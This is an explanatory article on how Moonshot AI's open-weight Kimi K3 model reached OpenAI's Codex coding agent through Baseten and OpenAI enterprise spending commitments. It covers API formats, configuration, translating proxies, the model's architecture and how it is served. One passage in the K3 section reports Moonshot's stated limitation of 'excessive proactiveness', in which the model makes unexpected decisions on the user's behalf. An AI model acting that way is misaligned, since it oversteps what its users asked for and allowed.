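# Kimi K3 in OpenAI's Codex: how a Chinese open-weight model came to be sold through OpenAI's enterprise contracts

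## The companies, the product and the contract involved

Kimi K3 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program in which a model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes a software task. Baseten is an American company that runs models for other businesses. On 29 September 2026, US time, Philip Kiely of Baseten wrote on X that company teams could now use Kimi K3 inside Codex and pay for it with money they had already committed to spend with OpenAI. 新浪财经 (2026), or Sina Finance, reported the post the next morning in Beijing and added that Tibo Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex at OpenAI, had reposted it with an approving comment.

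Baseten formally announced a partnership with OpenAI. According to IT之家's *中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系，Kimi K3接入Codex企业通道* (2026), Baseten presented itself as one of the first companies to supply open models through OpenAI's new marketplace for business customers. Baseten runs the model and developers reach it through Codex, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI's enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026). A customer therefore uses Moonshot's model on servers Baseten operates, through OpenAI's program and under a contract with OpenAI.

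### How a coding agent fixes a failing test

When a developer opens Codex in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing test, Codex puts much more text in front of that request to form the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what Codex adds: standing instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs shell commands on the developer's machine), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any rules the developer has stored, and the name of the current folder. Codex then sends the prompt to a server that runs the model, using an interface that OpenAI calls the Responses API.

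The server returns either a final message for the developer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the first reply would probably call the shell tool with the command that runs the tests. The model executes nothing itself, so Codex runs the command, adds the call and its output (say, an error in a date-parsing function) to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The second reply might be a call to print the faulty file, the third a call to edit it, and the fourth a call to run the tests again. If the tests now pass, the fifth reply is a final message describing the fix, and the loop stops.

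The model wrote the five replies in this story, and the harness, the software around it, did everything else. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* divides the work the same way, with the model reasoning at each step while the harness executes commands, gathers results and manages permissions. It also says the harness decides when the loop ends. Bolin explains more exactly that Codex continues as long as the replies contain tool calls and stops when one does not. How long a task runs, and therefore how much it costs, depends heavily on the model.

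The server address is a setting in Codex, which can send its prompts to any server that implements the Responses API. For this reason, InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) called the command-line version model-agnostic. That is accurate for the connection to the server, but Codex also ships with instructions for particular OpenAI models, and Bolin gives the file for GPT-5.2-Codex as an example. Another company's model can therefore run in Codex but may not perform as well there as the models OpenAI tuned Codex for.

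The loop also makes coding agents expensive. Models read and write text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Codex sends the full history with every request. If the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000, the first five prompts are 10,000, 12,000, 14,000, 16,000 and 18,000 tokens long, for a total of 70,000. The server had already processed 52,000 of those tokens in an earlier request. Providers can store the intermediate results of that processing and charge less for the repeated part, which then appears on the bill as cached input.

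Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin lists switching models mid-conversation among the actions that break this match. A developer who starts a task with an OpenAI model and switches to Kimi K3 partway through will probably pay the full input price for the conversation history when they switch.

Codex could avoid some of the resending if the server stored the conversation. Bolin gives two reasons why it does not. Independent requests are simpler for whoever operates the server, and they suit customers with zero data retention, which means the provider promises not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Both advantages also turned out to help an outside company like Baseten.

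### Open weights and the companies that run them

A language model consists of a network design and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets during training. OpenAI does not release the weights of its flagship models, so customers can use those models only through OpenAI or a company it has an agreement with. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model under the terms of its licence. The press often calls such models open source, but "open weights" is more accurate because developers who release weights usually keep back the training data and much of the training code.

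A business can therefore use the model without sending anything to the company that made it, and it can choose among providers. On 5 October 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers selling access to Kimi K3, and their speeds could differ greatly even at similar prices. Relace charged $0.652 per million input tokens and produced about 150 tokens a second. InferenceNet charged $0.67 and produced 7 tokens a second, after a wait of nearly a minute for the first one. These figures come from a single day, but they show how much a customer's experience depends on the company running the model.

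Such a company is called an inference provider, because inference means running a trained model to get an answer. In WorkOS's *Baseten is betting big on open source models* (2026), Kiely describes the job as getting the GPU, putting the model on it and making it run fast. GPUs are the specialised chips on which most large models run. None of these steps is easy with a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the precision that ModelIndex.ai gives for both Relace and InferenceNet, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a provider has to spread them over many GPUs and keep those GPUs synchronised.

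Activant Capital's *AI infrastructure compute*, an investor's paper, describes the routine work a firm takes on if it hosts a model itself: choosing chips, attaching fast storage, packaging the right versions of drivers and libraries, and adding capacity when demand jumps. Idle machines cost money, so operators shut them down, and the next user has to wait while they restart. A developer like Moonshot can leave all of this to others once the weights are out. Moonshot gave Baseten access to Kimi K3's weights before the public release, which allowed Baseten to offer the model on the day it came out, according to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*.

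### Moonshot AI, Baseten and OpenAI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among its early investors. Moonshot uses the name Kimi for both its chatbot and its models. Kimi K2.5 was in Baseten's catalogue by February 2026, followed by K2.6, K2.7 and K2.7 Code, which Baseten described as a model for long engineering tasks. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and was then the largest open-weight model. Baseten's *Changelog* (2026) gave 25 September, ten weeks later, as the date for retiring K2.6 and K2.7. Customers who had built on them could still download the weights, but they would have to find another company to run them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled a further-trained successor to K3 in October.

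Tuhin Srivastava, Amir Haghighat, Philip Howes and Pankaj Gupta founded Baseten in San Francisco in 2019 to help data scientists turn their models into working applications, according to Chen's February 2026 company profile, *Baseten*. The company had almost no revenue until the end of 2022. It turned to inference in 2023 and took in $2.7 million that year. It owns no data centres and rents capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Customers can pay by the minute for machines reserved for their own models, or by the token for popular open models that they share with other customers. Kimi K3 belongs to the per-token service, which dates from May 2025.

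Baseten's valuation has since risen quickly. Garfinkle (2025), in *Baseten, AI inference unicorn, raises $150 million at $2.15 billion valuation*, reported the September 2025 round. The research firm Sacra records $300 million at $5 billion the following January, half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, and $1.5 billion in June 2026, in two parts that valued Baseten at $11 billion and $13 billion. The company reported at the time of the June round that its revenue was about twenty times that of a year earlier and that it handled more than a billion model calls a day, according to Converge Digest's *Baseten raises $1.5 billion to expand AI inference infrastructure*.

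As it grew, Baseten pitched itself partly as a way to avoid large bills from the closed-model companies. Chen quotes Srivastava on customers "paying millions of dollars per quarter to OpenAI and Anthropic" who had come to Baseten to save money. Baseten's *The fastest path to production* still advertises open models at, by its own figures, up to a third of the cost. It also tells developers that they can keep the code they wrote for OpenAI's interface and change only the server address, the key and the model name. Baseten therefore competes for the same spending as OpenAI, which admitted it to its marketplace.

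OpenAI is best known for ChatGPT, which accounts for most of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported on the day of Kiely's post. It also has a large business selling to companies, through workplace subscriptions, Codex, and direct access to its models for firms that build them into their own products. By late 2025 it had a million business customers. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* lists the job site Indeed and the retailer Lowe's among them. In late September 2026, Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of around $1.4 trillion in a new funding round.

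During 2026 OpenAI's sales message shifted from its models towards getting companies to use them. In OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI*, an executive who had just finished a first quarter at the company wrote about serving customers in the systems they already rely on and finding the right pricing and packaging. In June OpenAI (2026) set up a network of partners to build, sell and deliver its products, arguing that organisation, rather than the models' capability, now held companies back. Letting customers use an OpenAI contract to buy other suppliers' products takes this shift further.

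### Spending commitments and the cost of a new supplier

Large companies usually buy computing under a spending commitment, a promise to spend at least a certain sum with a supplier over a fixed period, usually in return for a discount. Each purchase counts towards that sum. If a bank promises $6 million over twelve months and has spent $4 million with a few weeks left, under many such contracts it owes the remaining $2 million whether or not it finds a use for it. Anything useful it can buy with that $2 million is then close to free to the bank. If the bank is on course to use the whole sum, however, every dollar it spends on Kimi K3 is a dollar less for OpenAI's own models. It then gains only if Kimi K3 does the job more cheaply or better, or if buying it this way saves trouble.

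A single developer can open a pay-as-you-go account with Baseten at no charge and start within minutes. In a large firm the same step may take months, even for a trial that costs a few hundred dollars, because several departments have to agree to it. Security staff ask where the data goes, who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it. These are serious questions for a coding agent, since Codex sent a whole source file to the server in the example of the failing test. Suppliers prepare for such reviews with outside audits. Chen notes that Baseten has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Lawyers on both sides then negotiate confidentiality, liability and the handling of personal data. Finally, someone has to find the money in a budget that may have been set the year before.

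A purchase through an existing commitment avoids much of this. The money is already budgeted, and TechNode reported that customers need no separate supplier contract to use Kimi K3 in this way. Commitments can also be spent on products other than AI models. DevRev (2026), which sells software for customer and employee support, announced on 29 September that eligible companies could apply their OpenAI commitments to its products. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described the marketplace behind both offers as a catalogue of approved partner software. The customer's source code still goes to Baseten's servers, so a cautious firm may want its own security staff to review Baseten first, despite OpenAI's approval.

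## How Codex came to accept other companies' models, April 2025 to September 2026

Codex could run other companies' models almost from its first week. OpenAI released the original version, a command-line program called Codex CLI, on 16 April 2025 alongside two new models. The program was OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted the same day that Codex CLI had an Apache 2 licence, unlike Anthropic's rival agent, Claude Code. That licence lets anyone copy and change the program, including the part that connects it to a model.

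By 23 April contributors were fixing faults in what they called "non-openai mode", including one that affected Google's Gemini. Early instructions from OpenAI describe a `--provider` setting that offered Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Groq. It also offered OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users could also choose any other provider whose servers supported Chat Completions, an OpenAI interface from the GPT-3.5 era that much of the industry had copied. But the standing instructions that Willison quoted from the first release were written for an OpenAI model, and told it that Codex CLI "wraps OpenAI models".

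### The cloud version, the SDK and the App Server

In May 2025 OpenAI launched a cloud version of Codex that ran on the company's own codex-1 model and could work on many tasks in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). Each task had its own isolated machine, where Codex could edit code and run tests without touching the developer's computer.

In October 2025, OpenAI released the Codex SDK, a library that lets a programmer start Codex from inside another program with a few lines of TypeScript. The program gets its results in a structured form and can resume a task after a pause. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) also explained that the company had trained its GPT-5-Codex model specifically for this harness and had adjusted the harness's prompt, tool definitions and loop to suit such models, which gave them an advantage that no outside model had.

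The SDK suited background jobs better than interactive products. For those, OpenAI had built the App Server, which its engineer Celia Chen (2026) described in *Unlocking the Codex harness* on 4 February. An editor starts Codex as a separate process and exchanges structured messages with it. For example, the editor can send "run the tests", and Codex reports each step as it starts and finishes. If Codex needs permission to run a command, it sends the editor a request and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. OpenAI's editor extension had worked this way for some time. JetBrains wanted the same agent in its editors and Apple wanted it in Xcode, so OpenAI turned its internal protocol into one that outside companies could rely on.

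These releases let developers use Codex from more programs. The choice of model depended on a separate setting, which OpenAI was about to restrict.

### One format from February 2026

Until February 2026, Codex could communicate with a model's server through either Chat Completions or the newer Responses API, which OpenAI had introduced in early 2025. The Codex team announced in *Deprecating chat/completions support in Codex* that it would drop Chat Completions in early February 2026, writing that supporting both had made the code more complex, introduced faults and slowed new features. OpenAI removed Chat Completions that month (Vaughan, 2026, *The Completions-to-Responses Migration Pack*). The code change, titled *chore: nuke chat/completions API*, deleted 2,931 lines and added 268.

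Most users noticed nothing, because Codex already used the Responses API for OpenAI's own models. Users of other models had more trouble. One replied to the notice saying that Codex no longer worked with LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally that OpenAI had recommended. Another had failed to get Codex working with either vLLM or llama.cpp, two widely used programs for serving open models. A third complained that only OpenAI supported the Responses API. This was an exaggeration, but many services still offered only Chat Completions. For a while, Codex probably worked directly with fewer outside models than in April 2025.

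### The settings that connect Codex to another model

Codex reads its settings from a text file, `config.toml`, in a folder in the user's home directory. A developer who wants to use Kimi K3 from an outside provider adds something like this:

```toml
model = "kimi-k3"
model_provider = "example"

[model_providers.example]
name = "Example provider"
base_url = "ADDRESS OF THE PROVIDER'S SERVER"
env_key = "EXAMPLE_API_KEY"
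wire_api = "responses"
```

The first line gives the provider's name for the model, which on OpenRouter is `moonshotai/kimi-k3`. The second selects the block of provider settings below it. In that block, `name` is only a label, and `base_url` is the address to which Codex sends its requests. The `env_key` line names an environment variable, a value stored outside the settings file, from which Codex reads the customer's secret key. The last line sets the wire format, the structure of the messages that Codex and the server exchange.

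OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* uses these setting names, and Morph's *Codex config.toml (2026)* still listed them on 28 October. Morph, which sells access to models, added that `"responses"` is now the default and the only accepted wire format, so the last line is optional.

A software project can include its own Codex settings, but Codex ignores any provider settings among them and shows a warning. Otherwise, a developer who downloaded a stranger's project and marked it as trusted might unknowingly send source code to a server the stranger chose.

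Many organisations use the same settings while still using OpenAI's models. Stanford tells its staff and students to connect Codex to the university's gateway, with a Stanford key and GPT-5.4 as the model. A gateway passes requests on to the model's provider, so an organisation can record usage and control access in one place. Cloudflare publishes similar instructions for its gateway service. Codex also has a built-in connection to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and customers can use their existing Amazon credentials for it.

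### June 2026: developers discover the open-model mode

*OpenAI“最开放”一次，Codex不再独宠GPT*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on 21 June 2026, reported that Codex had opened to all open-source models overnight. Developers had found a mode in the documentation that connects Codex to a model on the user's own computer. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI then reminded people on X that the Codex app, command-line tool and SDK all worked with open models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reposted the reminder and said he had only just learned this.

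The mode already existed in November 2025, when Willison wrote about running Codex with gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on his own small Nvidia computer. The main change in June was that more people knew about it.

Some developers soon had problems. Filip Baturan, for example, wanted a GPT model to plan the work and a cheaper open model to carry it out. He found that Codex required both models to use the same protocol for tool calls, but many open models used a different one.

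### What breaks when the tool-call formats differ

Take the failing test from the earlier example. When the model decides to run the tests, the server has to send Codex an item in the form that Bolin sets out:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": "{\"command\": [\"pytest\", \"tests/test_dates.py\"]}",
  "call_id": "call_17"
}
```

Codex finds the tool named `shell`, runs the command and adds an item of type `function_call_output` to the conversation. The item has the same `call_id` as the call, so the model can match each result to its call even when it has made several at once.

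A Chat Completions server sends the same information in a different structure:

```json
{
  "tool_calls": [{
    "id": "call_17",
    "type": "function",
    "function": {
      "name": "shell",
      "arguments": "{\"command\": [\"pytest\", \"tests/test_dates.py\"]}"
    }
  }]
}
```

The two versions mean the same thing, but Codex looks for an item of type `function_call`, and the second version has none. In requests, Codex puts the conversation in a field named `input`, while a Chat Completions server reads it from one named `messages`. The two interfaces also use different labels for the pieces of a reply, which arrive as the model writes them.

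A server that offers only Chat Completions may have nothing at the address Codex calls, in which case the first request fails. 新智元 described less obvious failures, in which the server rejected the request's parameters or Codex could not interpret the reply. A server could also accept the request but leave the tool call in ordinary text. Codex would then find no tool call, treat the reply as the final message and stop, with the test still failing.

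The change in February affected DeepSeek, which OpenAI's early instructions had listed among the providers that Codex supported. By June 2026, entering DeepSeek's address in the settings no longer worked because DeepSeek's servers still used Chat Completions, according to a tutorial for the community tool CC Switch that 新智元 cited.

Kimi K3 had the same problem when it came out in July. Moonshot's own servers used Chat Completions, according to Vaughan's *Kimi K3 and the Largest Open-Weight Model Yet*. Vaughan still told readers to connect Codex to those servers directly, saying Codex would translate between the formats. That contradicts OpenAI's notice, and by then Codex no longer had the code for the older format, so a developer with a Moonshot key needed something else to do the translation.

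### Translating proxies and Baseten Switch

A translating proxy is a small program that runs between Codex and the model's server. The developer enters the proxy's address in the Codex settings, and Codex sends it requests in the Responses format. The proxy rewrites each request for Chat Completions, forwards it, and converts the reply back so that Codex receives the `function_call` item it requires. One such program, *opencodex*, translates streamed text, tool calls, reasoning and images in both directions, and lists Kimi among its supported models.

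The inference provider can instead do this work on its own servers by offering a Responses API endpoint, an address that accepts requests in that format. The customer then needs only the settings shown above. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider does not have to build the part of the API that stores conversations.

Some features do not carry over to other companies' models. Bolin lists web search among the tools that the Responses API supplies, so another company's server has to provide its own search or do without. OpenAI's models also return some of their reasoning in encrypted form. Codex sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. If a developer switches to Kimi K3 halfway through a task, the new model can read the earlier messages and command results but not that reasoning. Vaughan reported in July that Kimi K3 always reasoned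 at maximum effort, so setting Codex to low effort would either have no effect or cause an error, depending on the server.

Baseten Switch is a standalone router for the Mac that gives Codex and Claude Code access to the open models on Baseten's servers. Baseten's *How to run Kimi K3 in any harness* tells the developer to install Switch, turn it on for Codex with one command and start Codex with a saved group of settings named `baseten`. The developer can then use a menu at the top of the screen to choose whether requests go to OpenAI or to an open model. Baseten describes this as routing and does not explain where any translation takes place. Codex accepts only the Responses format, so either Switch or Baseten's servers must produce it.

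Switch can use different models for the main agent and its subagents. In large tasks, the main agent often plans and reviews while subagents carry out individual pieces. Baseten recommends Kimi K3 for the planning and a faster version of GLM-5.2, another open model, for the pieces. A dashboard shows what the same tokens would have cost on the closed models. Users can change models from a menu, but changing in the middle of a task still means paying full price for input, as described earlier, and a simple comparison of token prices may miss that cost.

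Correct translation does not guarantee good work, because the model still has to choose suitable tools and fill in their arguments properly over dozens of steps. 新智元 warned that OpenAI had not promised that complex tool use would work with any particular open model, and that developers had to test each one.

### The platform and the Agents API, August and September 2026

OpenAI began to present Codex as a general platform on 14 August, when Bonamy and Choi (2026), in *Codex as a platform*, invited developers to build the harness into software for support, security and other work. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, but 38.3% with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With that harness, it also wrote about a sixth as much text. Such gains help explain why developers wanted Codex even when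 they did not want OpenAI's models. The harness was open, but Bonamy and Choi wrote that "model access and managed services remain separate".

The Agents API, which OpenAI released as a public beta on 10 September, is one of those managed services. OpenAI keeps Codex running and recovers from failures, which companies using the SDK or the App Server had to do themselves on their own machines. A developer sends a task and specifies a model, a set of tools and a place to run commands, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) explains. Commands can run on a machine OpenAI provides, one the developer controls, or one from a partner such as Cloudflare or Modal. OpenAI charges for the model, the tools and any machine it supplies, but not for running the harness.

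OpenAI was catching up here. TMTPost's *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* pointed out that Anthropic had offered a similar managed service since April 2026 and Google since May.

Developers using the Agents API can choose which machine runs the commands, but it is less clear whether they can choose another company's model. The examples in OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI bills for the model at its own API rates. The privacy terms are also less favorable to customers than those of the command-line tool. The service stores the session so that work can continue later, and for now it does not support zero data retention, even if the commands run on the customer's own machines. A company that requires zero data retention would have to keep running the harness itself.

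### Local models, outside accounts and OpenAI contracts

By September, then, "Codex runs open models" could describe three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What the customer needs | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | The customer's own hardware | A program such as Ollama or LM Studio, and enough memory | For hardware and electricity |
| Outside account | The provider's servers | An account and key, plus a Responses endpoint or a proxy | The provider, directly |
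| OpenAI contract | A partner's servers, such as Baseten's | An eligible OpenAI enterprise contract | From the OpenAI spending commitment |

The reports in June were mostly about local models. When a developer starts Codex with `--oss`, it connects to Ollama or LM Studio on the same computer. 新智元 wrote that no code then leaves the machine. This is true of requests to the model, as long as the developer also keeps Codex's other tools off the network. By default, Codex still sends OpenAI anonymous usage data, including the model's name, though users can turn this off. OpenAI therefore probably knows roughly how often people use Codex with other companies' models. Kimi K3 is too large for almost anyone to run locally.

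Customers usually use a model of that size through an account with an outside provider. OpenRouter, which Vaughan's July guide gave as an alternative to Moonshot's own servers, works this way. So does Baseten Switch, where Baseten charges the customer for requests sent to its models. A large company that does this has to take on a new supplier, which buying through its OpenAI contract largely avoids.

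## Kimi K3: design, release and test results, July 2026

Kimi K3 was about two and a half months old when Baseten made it available in Codex in September. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 in its chatbot, in its coding agent, Kimi Code, and through its API. The launch post on Kimi's website said the weights would be released by 27 July, so for eleven days the public could use K3 but not download it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that the weights were not yet available, and cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model would do real work.

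Moonshot said in its launch post that K3 performed worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but better than the other models it had tested. It also acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two stronger models. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the same overall ranking.

vLLM (2026) reported on 22 July that selected partners, approved by Moonshot and the vLLM team, had begun testing deployments of K3 with unreleased code. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July under its own licence. It did not release the training data, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the data's size, sources and labelling as undisclosed. Baseten began offering K3 on "day 0", which was probably 27 July. On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, listed access only through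 Moonshot's own API.

### Experts and active parameters

K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, lists 93 layers, all but one of which contain 896 small networks called experts. Each of these layers has its own router, which scores the experts for each token and picks 16. Two more experts process every token, and the layer combines the results. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, or 3.7% of the total.

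The dimensions also indicate that nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts. Each expert takes in 3,584 numbers and works with 3,072 internally. Experts of this type normally have three tables of that size, or about 33 million parameters per expert. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to roughly 2.72 trillion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. Most experts are idle at any moment, but the operator has to keep all of them in fast memory because any of them may be used for the next token. K3 therefore requires about as much calculation per token as a model with 100 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 2.8 trillion.

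### Attention over a million tokens

K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. This is useful in Codex because the harness resends a history that grows with every step.

In standard attention, each layer stores an entry for every earlier token, and the model reads all of these entries to process each new token. Memory use and computation therefore grow with the conversation. K3 uses standard attention in only 24 of its layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a memory of fixed size. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes this memory as a 128-by-128 matrix of numbers. Each KDA layer has 96 such matrices, one for each of its attention heads, which work in parallel.

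For every token, KDA updates the matrix S in the following way, adapted from the formulas in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026):

```
F      = D S_old           fade the old memory
u      = β (v − Fᵀ k)      work out the correction
S_new  = F + k uᵀ          write the correction
output = S_newᵀ q          read from the memory
```

The layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from the current token. The key determines where in the memory the value goes, and the query determines what the layer looks up. D shrinks each row of the matrix by its own factor, so some information can fade quickly while other information lasts a long time. β sets how strongly the layer writes.

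KDA changes the memory by a fraction, β, of the difference between what the memory returns and what it should return. Suppose the memory holds a single number, 5, under a key of 1, and the new value is 8. With no fading and a β of 0.5, KDA adds half the difference, 1.5, and the memory now holds 6.5. Plain linear attention, an older method, would add half of 8 and reach 9. Its memory keeps growing as the text goes on, and old and new information mix.

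KDA layers save a lot of memory in long conversations. At 32 bits per number, the 96 matrices in one KDA layer take up about 6 megabytes, regardless of the text's length. A full-attention layer in K3 stores roughly a kilobyte per token, or more than a gigabyte at the maximum length. At that length, the 24 full-attention layers need about 25 to 30 gigabytes for one conversation, and using full attention in all 93 layers would take over 100 gigabytes. Moonshot kept the 24 because a matrix of fixed size cannot hold everything exactly.

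K3 accepts a million tokens of context, but using the full window did not improve its score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. It scored 90.4 with the full window and 91.2 when the harness condensed the history at 300,000 tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot reported benchmark scores at the million-token length but no measurements of attention sinks, a fault in which a model wastes much of its attention on the first token.

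Moonshot also changed how information moves up through the layers. Normally each layer adds its output to one running sum, and the early layers' contributions become hard to pick out. With K3's Attention Residuals, a layer can vary how much it takes from each earlier block of layers. Moonshot says this makes training about 25% more efficient with less than 2% overhead, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a reference page on the model. Moonshot puts the total gain over Kimi K2, including the effects of the sparser experts and better training data, at about 2.5 times.

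K3 can also read images, using a separate encoder with 401 million parameters, but it produces only text. A coding agent can use the image input to look at a screenshot of a page it has just built and correct the layout.

### Reasoning that the harness has to return

K3 always reasons before it answers. It offered only maximum reasoning effort at launch, as Vaughan reported, but the model card now lists low, high and max settings, with max as the default.

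K3 is unusually sensitive to whether its earlier reasoning is kept. Moonshot trained it on conversations that kept all the earlier reasoning, so the harness has to send back each complete reply, including the reasoning text and the tool calls. If it does not, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model, output quality "may become highly unstable", according to the launch post on Kimi's website. In the example of the failing test, K3's reasoning might attribute the fault to how the code handles time zones, and K3 might then request a file. If a translating proxy drops the reasoning, K3 receives the file on the next step without its earlier explanation of why the file was needed.

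Switching to K3 in the middle of a Codex task loses the cache, but Moonshot's warning about quality is probably the better reason to avoid it, because K3 cannot read the encrypted reasoning of OpenAI's models. A proxy or provider must also carry K3's reasoning to Codex and back unchanged, as well as convert tool calls correctly.

Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" as another limitation. K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot recommends setting explicit limits in the system prompt or in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project rules that Codex also reads. According to vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, the model occasionally writes a tool call in a format that its own parser does not expect. The guide suggests checking each call and retrying if it is malformed. Without such a check, Codex could stop early, as it can after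 a badly translated call.

### How much memory the weights need

The earlier figure of 1.4 terabytes is based on four bits per parameter. K3's number format, MXFP4, uses four bits per number plus an eight-bit scaling factor for each group of 32 numbers, an average of 4.25 bits. Moonshot uses this format only for the experts that the router chooses from. SemiAnalysis lists the parts not stored in MXFP4, including the attention layers and the experts that process every token. Those parts probably use 16 bits per number.

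| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the router chooses from | 2.72 trillion | 4.25 | 1.45 TB |
| Everything else | about 55 billion | 16 | 0.11 TB |
| Total | about 2.78 trillion | | about 1.56 TB |

The 55 billion in the second row is the 104 billion active parameters minus those in the 16 experts chosen in each layer. Baseten's figure of "over 1.4TB" is consistent with this estimate.

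Providers often shrink a model after training by rounding its weights to four bits, which can reduce its accuracy. Moonshot instead applied the four-bit rounding during K3's training, from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model could adapt to it. A provider that uses the weights as published loses no accuracy relative to Moonshot's version, but has little room to shrink the model further.

K3 does not fit in the memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is about 1.5 terabytes in total. Eight of the newer B300s have up to 2.3 terabytes, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight of them. It gives 16 chips as the minimum for the B200 generation. The memory left over on the B300 machine has to hold the stored conversations of everyone using the model at that moment, so the machine would not serve many developers at once. Moonshot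 recommends groups of 64 or more chips with fast connections between them.

Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* illustrates how difficult the model is to run. An early setup at Umans, a provider with no Moonshot partnership, was fast, at 50 to 64 tokens a second for each user, but handled only two sessions at a time on each pair, presumably of servers. Umans called this a lab result and then tried three other setups. A company that wanted K3 only for its own programmers would have to do similar work and also pay for the machines at night and at weekends, so for nearly all customers open weights mean a choice of provider.

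### What Baseten built for the first day

Baseten chose Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. One copy of K3 uses eight GPUs, so a rack holds nine copies. The GPUs come in groups of four. Splitting a model across groups is usually slow because the parts have to exchange results constantly, but the connections within this rack are fast enough to make it practical.

Baseten next needed software that could run the new design. It started from unreleased versions of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, and applied what it learned to its own system. Everyone involved had substantial work to do. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, wrote that with K3 "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere".

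Caching was one of the hardest parts. With standard attention, a server can reuse its stored entries up to the point where two prompts stop matching. KDA overwrites its memory at each token, so the server can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of that memory. Saving a copy after every token would use far too much space. vLLM can save copies at fixed intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens, and also saves one at the end of each prompt. In the earlier example, Codex's first two prompts were 10,000 and 12,000 tokens long. The copy from the end of the first prompt lets the server process only the 2,000 new tokens in the second. If it saved copies only at fixed intervals, it would not have one yet and would have to process all 12,000.

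Baseten runs many copies of K3 in several regions, and a saved state helps only if the next request reaches a copy that can use it. Baseten built a routing system for this with Nvidia's Dynamo toolkit. It says the share of input that a server can reuse affects how much work each copy gets through more than any other factor. The server has to split the whole prompt into tokens again even when everything else is in the cache, so Baseten wrote a new program for this step that is up to 18 times faster on long inputs than tiktoken, a widely used tokenizer.

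Baseten also used speculative decoding to speed up output. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Baseten does not give its own speeds, but with this method vLLM increased output speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, and LMSYS went from about 113 to 423. Code gains more than most text because it is easier to predict. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in coding and similar tasks and 2.6 in creative writing.

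Baseten blames most quality problems on the code around the model, which assembles the prompt, separates the reasoning from the answer and extracts tool calls. It repeatedly checked its service with Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that Moonshot runs for providers. Baseten says this code may have to produce output in the Chat Completions format, the "messages" format "or another standard", but does not mention the Responses format that Codex needs.

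A test score from Moonshot's API applies to Baseten's K3 only if Baseten reproduces the model faithfully. Providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, and sometimes introduce bugs, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On 4 August it introduced an index that compares providers' versions of an open model with a copy it runs itself from the official weights, but the index did not yet include K3.

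### Coding scores and the harnesses behind them

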